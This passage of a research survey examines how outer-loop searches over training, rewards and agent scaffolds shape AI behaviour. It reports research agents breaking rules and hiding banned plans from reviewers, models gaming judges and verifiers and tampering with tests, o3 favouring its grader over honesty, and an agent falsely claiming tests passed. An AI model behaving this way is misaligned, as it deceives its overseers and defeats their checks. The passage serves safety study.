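| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 1 |
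| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 2 |

Defection spreads to one more agent, then dies out once both defectors' earlier defection lowers their own payoffs. In this simplified case, copying preserves cooperation but would not create it, because a lone cooperator among defectors would earn −1 and disappear at once.

Two control experiments separated the explanations. The first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval. Agents cooperated only if the interval length, T, was greater than 1, so a longer horizon is enough by itself. The second had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, and again counted only immediate reward. A Q-learning agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated,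 when rewards are higher. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, though only when the researchers chose its first experiences to make this possible. An outer loop can therefore reveal a hidden incentive, but so can some ordinary learning algorithms.

### A forecast that changes what it predicts

In the second test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its loss is the mean squared error, so the best prediction is zero for both if we ignore how predictions affect later numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

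Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Predicting each number's mean then gives a total squared error of 2 on average. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the second number has an average error of about 1.25 on that number but none on the first. It lowers its total loss by making the first number easier to predict. Gradient descent alone does not find this strategy, because predicting above 0.5 raises the loss at the current step and reduces it only at the next. Population-based training often did find it when populations were large, even though the loss function was the same.

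### Readers who drift

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted what each user would click and used those predictions to choose the top article. Users became more interested in the topics the network showed them, and the types who liked their top articles visited more often. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with or without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

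With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate faster, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. In this experiment, the outer loop only copied the more accurate networks over the less accurate ones every ten steps, and did not tune any settings.

Greater accuracy could explain part of the extra drift, so the researchers also compared equally accurate recommenders. Above 60% accuracy, those from population-based training changed their users more, but at low accuracy they changed them less. This suggests that only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive. The researchers built the users' suggestibility into the simulation, so the simulation is not evidence of how much real recommenders change people. The results held only if the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than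 individual interests.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to another copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns during that interval to an environment it has already influenced.

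In the dilemma, a learner's reward then depends on whether the previous occupant of its environment cooperated. If that occupant did so with probability q, the expected reward is

q − p/2 − 1/2.

The learner's own p now only lowers its reward, so the outer loop should no longer favour cooperators. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with plain training. One exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

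Swapping recommenders between copies did not work in the news simulation. Each copy started with the same users, but their interests diverged, so a recommender moved to a new copy had users who needed different recommendations. Swapping mostly made learning harder without population-based training, and did not noticeably reduce the drift with it. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method does not suit environments that diverge. Real groups of readers would presumably diverge too.

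### What an outer loop can reach through settings alone

Population-based training influences behaviour unusually directly because it selects weights many times within one training run. An outer loop that can only change settings affects behaviour only through the effect of those settings on training.

In the dilemma, agents start with random weights and cooperate half the time on average, which earns −1/4 per step. Training then lowers their reward towards −1/2. A search over the learning rate alone would do best by choosing one so low that the agents barely learn. That would preserve their initial cooperation but could not increase it except by chance. Copying weights can increase cooperation, because it spreads the most cooperative agents through the population.

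A standard architecture search creates no incentive to influence the data, because it discards each candidate's weights and uses a fixed set of validation images, so no answer can change the next image. The incentive would return if engineers scored the candidates on live users. The search could then select architectures whose trained networks happened to change people more, though it could not copy the networks. The original argument is therefore strongest when all candidates are trained from scratch and their answers cannot affect the test data.

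### Scoring training methods on safety

The scores in these experiments measured ordinary performance, but engineers can also search for training procedures that improve a model's conduct. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes such a search, run through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers took small language models with ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, power seeking and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method to reduce it.

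Each candidate is a complete training program. The agents choose the loss and build the data, so people still set the score and some rules but no longer set the training objective. In each cycle, an agent reads the results so far, proposes a method and describes it in a short paper. If a monitoring model approves the code, the method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result. The rules forbid using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.

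The score is the geometric mean of a method's results on three to five safety benchmarks. Each result is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the method closes. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the third, it scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

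Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception, 79% for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. Picking the best of roughly 150 noisy results inflates such figures, so the tests on unseen material are better evidence.

- **Hidden benchmarks:** for all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these were close to the originals, such as new games from the same collection, and others changed the setting.
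- **Larger models:** the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- **Simulated conversations:** Petri, an auditing system in which a language model invents new scenarios and judges the responses, found less misbehaviour in almost every comparison. The researchers had not used Petri to choose these methods.

The gains did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. This fits the idea that a model can do well on the scored inputs without behaving well more widely. Many training procedures can raise scores on one benchmark without changing much else, but fewer can raise scores on several different ones.

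The search also lowered performance where the limits were loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within the margin of error, so the methods passed. But if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

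The agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, they imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or hid the nature of a banned plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more reward-seeking researcher could manipulate the evaluation itself.

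In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model, which is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But this time the Petri score guided the search, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour outside Petri. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, which removes one way of improving the score without improving behaviour.

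They did not test whether any of the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often train models this way, and it can spread traits that nobody chose to reward.

### Traits that spread with reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how this can happen. If a trait tends to occur in answers that earn high reward, training makes it more common even though the reward function never mentions it. The paper uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, whose selection term is

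change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z = the trait, w = how strongly selection favours an answer, and Cov = their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers sound confident, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If an update doubles the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 53.3%, even though confidence itself is not rewarded. In the paper's toy experiments, traits linked to reward became more common and those linked to low reward became less common, as the equation predicts, while a trait that no answer displayed could not change.

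Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that.

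Variety in training environments could favour general strategies over local tricks. With 10,000 practice attempts in one environment, a model can perfect a trick that works only there. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 100, but a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reaches a similar conclusion, assuming that reward-seeking makes a model more successful on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local skills do. In its simulations, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

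Those conditions may not hold. The toy model assumes that a model's direct skill at a task does not help it reason about reward, which its author considers unrealistic. A commenter also points out that arithmetic is useful in many environments but is not reward-seeking. Variety in training can also prevent bad goals. For example, placing the coin at random in a few CoinRun levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Variety removes strategies that work only in familiar places, but if an agent that does what its users want earns the same reward as one that does what its grader wants, both may survive.

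Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behaviour the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication on the open model Olmo 3, found no such effect. Neither experiment isolates the effect of variety.

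Developers choose the mix of training environments, but an automated search could choose it instead. If the prediction is right, a search that adds environments because they raise the score could also change how the model pursues reward, even though every reward function stays as people wrote it.

### Ends and means

Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure is an incomplete specification, because the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how a system achieves its goal. For AI safety, this means that people can set both the training objective and the score without settling whether a recommender will predict its readers or change them. An engineer who adds an outer loop has changed part of the specification, and should test the new procedure even if the old one behaved well with the same loss. The dilemma is small enough to use as a test before any large training run.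 Passing it would show only that the procedure hides this one incentive, since a remedy that had worked in both small tests failed in the news simulation.

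## Search over reward functions written by language models

A search over reward functions produces the training objective itself. People still set the score, but the learner is never trained on it. Every change to the learner's weights comes from a reward that the search proposed, and the search uses the score only to accept or reject learners that have already been trained.

### Choosing a reward by its results

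Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this problem a formal statement. They take an agent with a fixed way of learning, a set of environments, and a fitness measure F that gives a number to everything the agent does in its lifetime. The reward design problem is then:

maximise the average of F(h(R)) over all reward functions R in the search space,

where h(R) is the history of an agent that learns from R, and the average runs over the environments. F is the score and R is the training objective. R matters only through its results, so it need not resemble F.

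Singh and colleagues read this as a model of evolution. Reproductive success comes too late and too rarely for an animal to learn from it. Evolution selected internal rewards, such as the relief of hunger, that push animals from moment to moment towards things that helped their ancestors reproduce. Each animal then learns the specifics during its lifetime, such as where the nearest water is. A reward search also selects the rewards that guide learning, whereas an architecture search leaves them unchanged.

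In their first experiment, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. F goes up by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to F, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns at random soon after a drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
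|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalises thirst by 0.04 while the agent is hungry, which is most of the time. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on eating alone had such a penalty. When the penalty was too large, agents drank so much that they seldom ate.

With unlimited time, the agent's learning rule would find the best behaviour even if the agent were rewarded only for eating. But the agent lives for only 75,000 steps, so the designed reward compensates for this limit by also penalising thirst, which teaches the agent sooner that water is useful.

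It also gives the agent an aim that F does not contain. In a world with water but no food, an agent with this reward would learn to stay by the water, although its fitness would be zero whatever it did. In one version of the second experiment, food appeared inside boxes only after 10,000 steps. The best reward function similarly rewarded a hungry agent for opening boxes, so the agent opened them throughout the first half of its life, when this added nothing to its fitness. The extra aim was useful later, but the search would also have kept it if it had been useful in the tests and harmful elsewhere.

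### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

Engineers often guide an agent by adding a bonus to its reward, a practice called shaping. A poorly chosen bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. It rode in circles near the starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

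*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theory of shaping, illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step forward adds a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a net reward of 2 − 1 = 1. If there is no time limit and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, repeating these two steps forever earns more than the 100 for finishing.

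Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of bonus in 1999. Choose any function P that gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

g·P(s′) − P(s),

where g is the discount, the factor by which the agent values a reward less for each step it has to wait. Any policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the old one, and the reverse holds too.

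The proof rests on cancellation. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions have the discounted sum

[g·P(s₁) − P(s₀)] + g·[g·P(s₂) − P(s₁)] + g²·[g·P(s₃) − P(s₂)] + … = −P(s₀).

The value of P at every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The total depends only on where the agent starts, and no choice of actions can increase it. This assumes that P is bounded and equals zero wherever the task ends.

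In Klassen's example, suppose g = 1 and P rises by 3 with each step forward. A step forward now gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, and a step back gives −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back gives a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

The theorem holds for any P, but a good choice speeds up learning. The ideal P is the total reward that the best policy would earn from each state, because the next reward then shows which action is right. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, a rough version is minus the number of steps to the goal. The theorem guarantees only that the best policies stay the same, so an agent that stops learning early may behave differently under a different P.

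### Eureka

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to search for reward functions. Earlier searches mostly adjusted numbers in a template that people supplied, whereas Eureka can write any reward function that Python can express. Researchers compare most later systems with it.

1. **Context.** GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, without its reward function. The code shows which quantities a reward could use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
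2. **Proposal.** It writes 16 reward functions, each with named components.
3. **Training.** The system trains a robot from scratch on each one with the same standard learning rule, and measures F.
4. **Reflection.** A program writes a report on the best reward, giving the value of each component and of F at several points during training.
5. **Revision.** GPT-4 reads that reward and its report, and writes 16 new versions.

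Each search produces 80 reward functions over five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task. In one example, where a robot hand has to turn an object, GPT-4 changed a constant in the rotation term, rewrote the term for the distance between the fingers and the object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

The report on components matters because F measures how well the robot did but doesn't show which part of the reward was at fault. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

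Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those of the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because their detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of the 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29. However, the learning rule's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

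Expert-written rewards are also a modest standard for comparison. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not optimal. Engineers who work this way are running the same search by hand, with fewer candidates.

Ma and colleagues also compared the values of Eureka's rewards with those of the human-written rewards on the nine tasks of the first group. Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated, yet the robots trained on them performed much better than those trained on the human rewards. A human-set F therefore leaves the training objective largely unconstrained, and a search can satisfy F with an objective that no engineer would have written.

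A weak correlation between two rewards does not show that the robots trained on them learned different aims. In Klassen's example, the original reward is −1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, while the safely shaped reward is 2 and −4. The original reward is the same for both steps, so it cannot predict the shaped one, yet both rewards have the same best policy. Two rewards can also agree in almost every situation but differ in the one that matters. To find out whether a strange reward has produced a strange aim, researchers would have to test the trained robots in new situations, which Ma and colleagues did not do in their comparison.

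### A bonus for staying close

Nothing in Eureka keeps a bonus in the safe form, and a program for a reward can easily break it. Suppose a robot has to dock at a charging station. The reward code pays 0.5 for every step that the robot spends within a metre of the station, and 20 for docking, which ends the task. With g = 0.99, waiting next to the station for ever is worth

0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50,

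so a robot that learns well will never dock.

The theorem shows how to fix this. Suppose P is minus the distance to the station in metres. A robot that waits one metre away earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1 if it waits forever. A robot that docks from there earns a bonus of 0 + 1 = 1. The bonuses are equal, so the 20 points for docking make docking the better choice.

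Whether F exposes the faulty reward depends on what F measures and where.

- **F counts dockings.** The waiting robot scores 0%, and the search discards its reward.
- **F counts tests that end within a metre of the station.** The waiting robot scores 100%, the same as one that docks, and the search may keep either.
- **F counts dockings, but only in open rooms.** Suppose the code pays 60 for docking. In an open room, docking beats waiting by 60 to 50, and the robot scores 100%. Now put a wall between the robot and the station, so that the way round takes 40 steps. Docking is then worth about 60 × 0.99³⁹ ≈ 40, and waiting at the wall is worth 50.

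The third case resembles CoinRun, where agents ran to the right because the coin had always been there during training, but it is harder to fix. CoinRun's reward was correct, so training on levels with moved coins improved the agents. If the docking robot keeps training in rooms with walls, it will learn to wait, because its reward favours waiting there.

Real searches use terms of this kind. *EvoNav* (2026) describes a search over rewards for robots that move among people. It starts from a reward with a large bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and a term for the negative distance to the goal. The distance term lowers the total reward at every step, so the robot no longer gains by waiting. The opposite risk is that the robot gains by crashing early, which happens if the collision penalty is smaller than the total distance penalty over a long trip.

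Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, using a person's written comments in place of the automatic report. The robot ran slightly slower than the one from the ordinary search, so a search that ranked the two by speed would have rejected it. But its gait was safer and steadier, and a large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both robots preferred it.

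### Better searches for the same F

Most successors keep a human-set F and search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the rewards tried so far in a tree. Eureka continues only from the best reward of the last round, but RF-Agent can return to an earlier branch, combine components from several good rewards, or ask the language model for a reward unlike any in the tree. The model also estimates how likely a reward is to produce an expert robot. This estimate influences the next step of the search, but less as the search goes on.

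Gao and colleagues gave each method 80 reward functions per task. They scaled the results so that a robot trained directly on F scores 0 and one trained on the experts' reward scores 1. The table also gives the averages without the cabinet-opening task, which follow from their results for the individual tasks.

| Method and language model | Average of seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
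| Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

On the cabinet task, the experts' reward scored 0.11 and training on F scored 0.04, so the scale divides every result by a difference of 0.07, which is no larger than the variation between training runs. This turns RF-Agent's score of 0.79 into more than 10. Without that task, RF-Agent is still the better method, but its lead with GPT-4o is much smaller than in the full averages. The language model also matters, since Eureka's average without the cabinet task rose by more than a third with the stronger model.

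Other systems vary the same loop. *R²E* (2026) gives the language model several specialised roles, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules from earlier rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes two systems whose changes affect what the search controls. One, ROSKA, saves time by starting each robot from a blend of the previous best robot's weights and random ones. Habits learned under a discarded reward could then survive in the final robot, just as behaviour can survive in any starting weights that later training does not change. The other searches over observations as well as the reward, so it also decides what the robot can perceive.

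### When the model writes F too

Someone still has to write F, which is difficult for many tasks. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have the language model write F too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a plain-language description of the robot and its task. The model proposes ways to measure success and turns them into code. LEARN-Opt then selects the best reward by a vote among three such programs.

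Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. To judge the final rewards, they trained new robots with new random seeds and scored them on measures that people had written. The results for three of the tasks follow.

| Task and measure | Original human reward | Eureka, best run / average | LEARN-Opt, best run / average |
|---|---|---|---|
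| Four-legged "ant", speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

The best runs rival the human rewards, but the average run of either system is worse than the human rewards on all five tasks. Eureka's original results came from a stronger model, twice as many rewards per round and several restarts, so these findings don't contradict them. The gap between the best and average runs does show that such results depend heavily on picking the best of many attempts.

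Cardenoso and Caarls used human-written measures to identify the best of the ten runs, so LEARN-Opt's best results are not fully independent of those measures. When they also gave LEARN-Opt the measures during the search, its average on the ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about level with the human reward. The search found some excellent rewards using the model's own criteria for success, but it found good ones more reliably with the human-written measures.

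Newer systems leave even more of the design to the language model. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka that runs on GPT-6 Astra. The agent first builds the simulated environment and the evaluator, and both stay fixed while it revises the reward. This prevents the agent from making the test easier whenever a reward fails. But if the agent misunderstood the task in the first step, the mistake would affect both the reward and the evaluator. The evaluator would then give high scores to the wrong behaviour, and the people who wrote the task description would have to notice the mistake themselves.

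### Tests, rubrics and judges

Language model training has the same structure. Developers reward a model's answers with a grader, which may be a set of tests for code, a program that checks proofs, or another model that marks answers against a rubric (a list of criteria with points). Language models can write the tests and rubrics as well as apply them. Here R is the grader, and F is whatever people use to judge the finished model, such as expert ratings of a sample of its answers.

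Suppose a model writes a rubric for medical answers that gives two points for each relevant risk an answer mentions. Training on this rubric favours answers that list twenty risks, most of them remote. The rubric is a bonus for staying close to a good answer, but there is no theorem for it like the one on safe shaping. Doctors who rate the answers for usefulness would notice the fault, but a second language model might miss it if it shares the first one's idea of thoroughness.

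*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a case in which one model repeatedly revised its output to raise its score from a judge model. The scores kept rising while the true quality fell. Models can also exploit stricter graders, such as automatic checkers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training against an automatic checker, they found answers that passed the check without containing the intended rule. For example, if the checker tests only whether an answer labels the given examples correctly, a model can pass by listing the examples with their labels.

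*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) introduces a small environment that measures R and F separately. A model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle, but it can also tamper with the program that tests its solution. R is whether the solution passes the test, and F is whether it is correct. Khalifa found that a model can learn to tamper before reinforcement learning starts, by imitating example solutions produced by another model. It was enough for 1% of those examples to contain the trick. The tampering then resurfaced during reinforcement learning. A grader with a loophole is therefore more dangerous for some models than for others, and the results of testing it with one model may not hold for another.

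### Whether a model follows its grader or its users

Unlike Eureka's robots, a language model can have information about its reward function and fitness measure, and it can learn to work out what its grader rewards. In their experiment on OpenAI's o3, discussed earlier in connection with training procedures, Højmark and colleagues investigated which one a model follows when its grader conflicts with its users or developers. Ordinary behaviour cannot answer this, because a model that serves its users and one that tries to satisfy its grader act alike when the grader rewards what users want.

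The researchers therefore changed what the model believed.

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about an invented conflict. For example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
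3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them more often, the model sides with the grader, and the size of the difference shows how strongly. A simpler test would tell the model only what the grader prefers, but the model might then infer that users prefer it too and comply for their sake. Putting the preference into the prompt would also be unreliable, since a capable model may recognise the test.

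The clearest results concern honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
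|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% only looks like good behaviour. The leaders in those documents wanted the job finished, and the late version kept its word because it predicted that the grader would reward doing so. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

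On questions of coding style, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leaders, which suggests that it had not simply become more responsive to the contents of documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

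To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party. It partly failed for the version trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets. The changes between versions are therefore better evidence than any single figure. Another group had trained a version of the same model on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. That version's average shift towards the grader on one question of style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

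The evidence on ordinary training comes from a single run of o3 and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that other training setups could differ. The experiment also did not compare human-written graders with model-written ones, so it does not show that automating the grader makes this tendency worse.

In the reward design problem, F is an independent check because the agent learns only from R and cannot adapt to F. But a model that looks for graders may treat any evaluation as another grader and behave well for as long as it appears to be graded. A good result on F would then be weaker evidence of how the model will behave with its users. If a search repeatedly replaces the grader, such a model may also change its behaviour to suit each new one, including behaviour that developers thought was settled.

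Højmark and colleagues propose their measurement as an early warning, because a sudden rise in the model's preference for the grader could mean that the grader has begun to reward something the developers did not intend. A search over graders could run this check alongside F on the models it trains. Developers should keep the result out of the score, because a search that selected for a small difference might favour models that recognise the planted beliefs and hide their reaction. Højmark and colleagues already doubt, for the same reason, that the method will keep working on more capable models.

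## Search over whole agents

In a reward search, training still comes between the search and the robot's behaviour. A search over whole agents usually removes that step by freezing a language model's weights and varying the scaffold around the model: the prompts, tools, memory and code. Since all candidates run on the same weights, any systematic difference in their behaviour comes from the search.

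Write M for the frozen model and s for a scaffold. The search then tries to solve:

maximise S(M, s) over all s in the search space.

Unlike the formula for architecture search, this one contains no trained weights w\*(a), because agent search has no inner training loop. People call both kinds of search "design", but an architecture search leaves behaviour to training, while an agent search takes the trained model as given and selects behaviour directly.

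Swapping the labels would leave the winning cell in NAS-Bench-201 unchanged, but it would change the result of a search over whole agents. Suppose a search looks for an agent that predicts which papers a conference will accept, and someone swaps "accept" and "reject" in the labels. The search will favour a different agent, one that recommends the papers reviewers turned down, because the search is the only part of the system that learns from the labels.

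An agent search can even write an aim into a prompt in plain words. One line, such as "keep the customer talking", can make an agent steer many conversations towards the same outcome, so the claim that the search can add no aim of its own is false for agent search. But the score in an agent search measures the behaviour of the system that people will use, so it is better evidence about that behaviour than the score in an architecture search.

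### A program that writes agents

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) borrowed their outline from architecture search: a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. Most earlier methods searched only over prompts, but theirs searches over Python code, which can express any prompt, tool or sequence of steps. A language model called the meta agent writes the candidate agents.

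1. Fill an archive with known human designs, such as an agent that reasons step by step before answering.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a function. It then reviews its own design twice to check that it is new.
3. The system tests the agent on validation questions. If the code fails, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times.
4. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the process returns to step 2.

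GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The table compares their results after 30 rounds with those of human designs and of a search over prompts alone. The reading test uses an F1 score, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Test | Best human design | Searched prompt | Searched agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
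| Mathematics | 39.0% | 30.6% | 53.4% |
| Mixed subjects | 65.9% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

The gains in the last two rows are close to the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for those questions, whereas a better scaffold could catch its mistakes in reading and arithmetic. The improvement also carried over to new tests. An agent found on the mathematics test scored 69.5% on a second mathematics test, compared with 43.6% for the best human-designed agent.

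Hu and colleagues say the archive helped the search build on earlier ideas. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored highly when they first appeared. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested the archive's value in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* by changing what the meta agent could read. The table gives averages over four tests.

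| Designs shown to the meta agent | Best agent, questions used in the search | Same agent, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

Reading every earlier design gave worse results than ignoring them all. The best starting design averaged 49.0 on the new questions, so the searches found improvements, but the winners scored three to five points lower on the new questions than on the old ones. Part of that drop is expected when picking the highest of many noisy scores, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

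Hu and colleagues argue that searching over code can make agents safer, because people can read and audit the result. But El and colleagues warn that complex systems are difficult to audit before an automated loop runs them. Even when code is readable, an auditor can read every word of a prompt and still not know how the model will respond, because that depends on the weights.

### Agents that edit their own code

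The meta agent in that search never changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents edit their own code, so the designer is also what is being designed. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on a coding benchmark instead.

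A run starts with one simple agent that can execute commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes one improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This lets the search reach a better agent by way of a worse one, as happened twice in the history of the best agent.

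After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models stayed frozen, but the agents had learned to edit small parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

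Details of the code mattered a great deal. Two agents in the archive had changes meant to allow finer edits, but one solved 23.3% of its problems and the other 40.5%. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used. With that model, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of problems and the evolved one 59.5%.

The case for self-editing is that a better coder should also be better at improving its own code. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this idea. When they made the first agent the permanent editor of all the others, progress soon levelled off.

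### A detector that relied on the agent

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a problem closer to safety. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without using any tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers replaced the coding score with one that rewarded agents for getting rid of such false claims. A detector checked for these claims using markers that the agent's own code produced.

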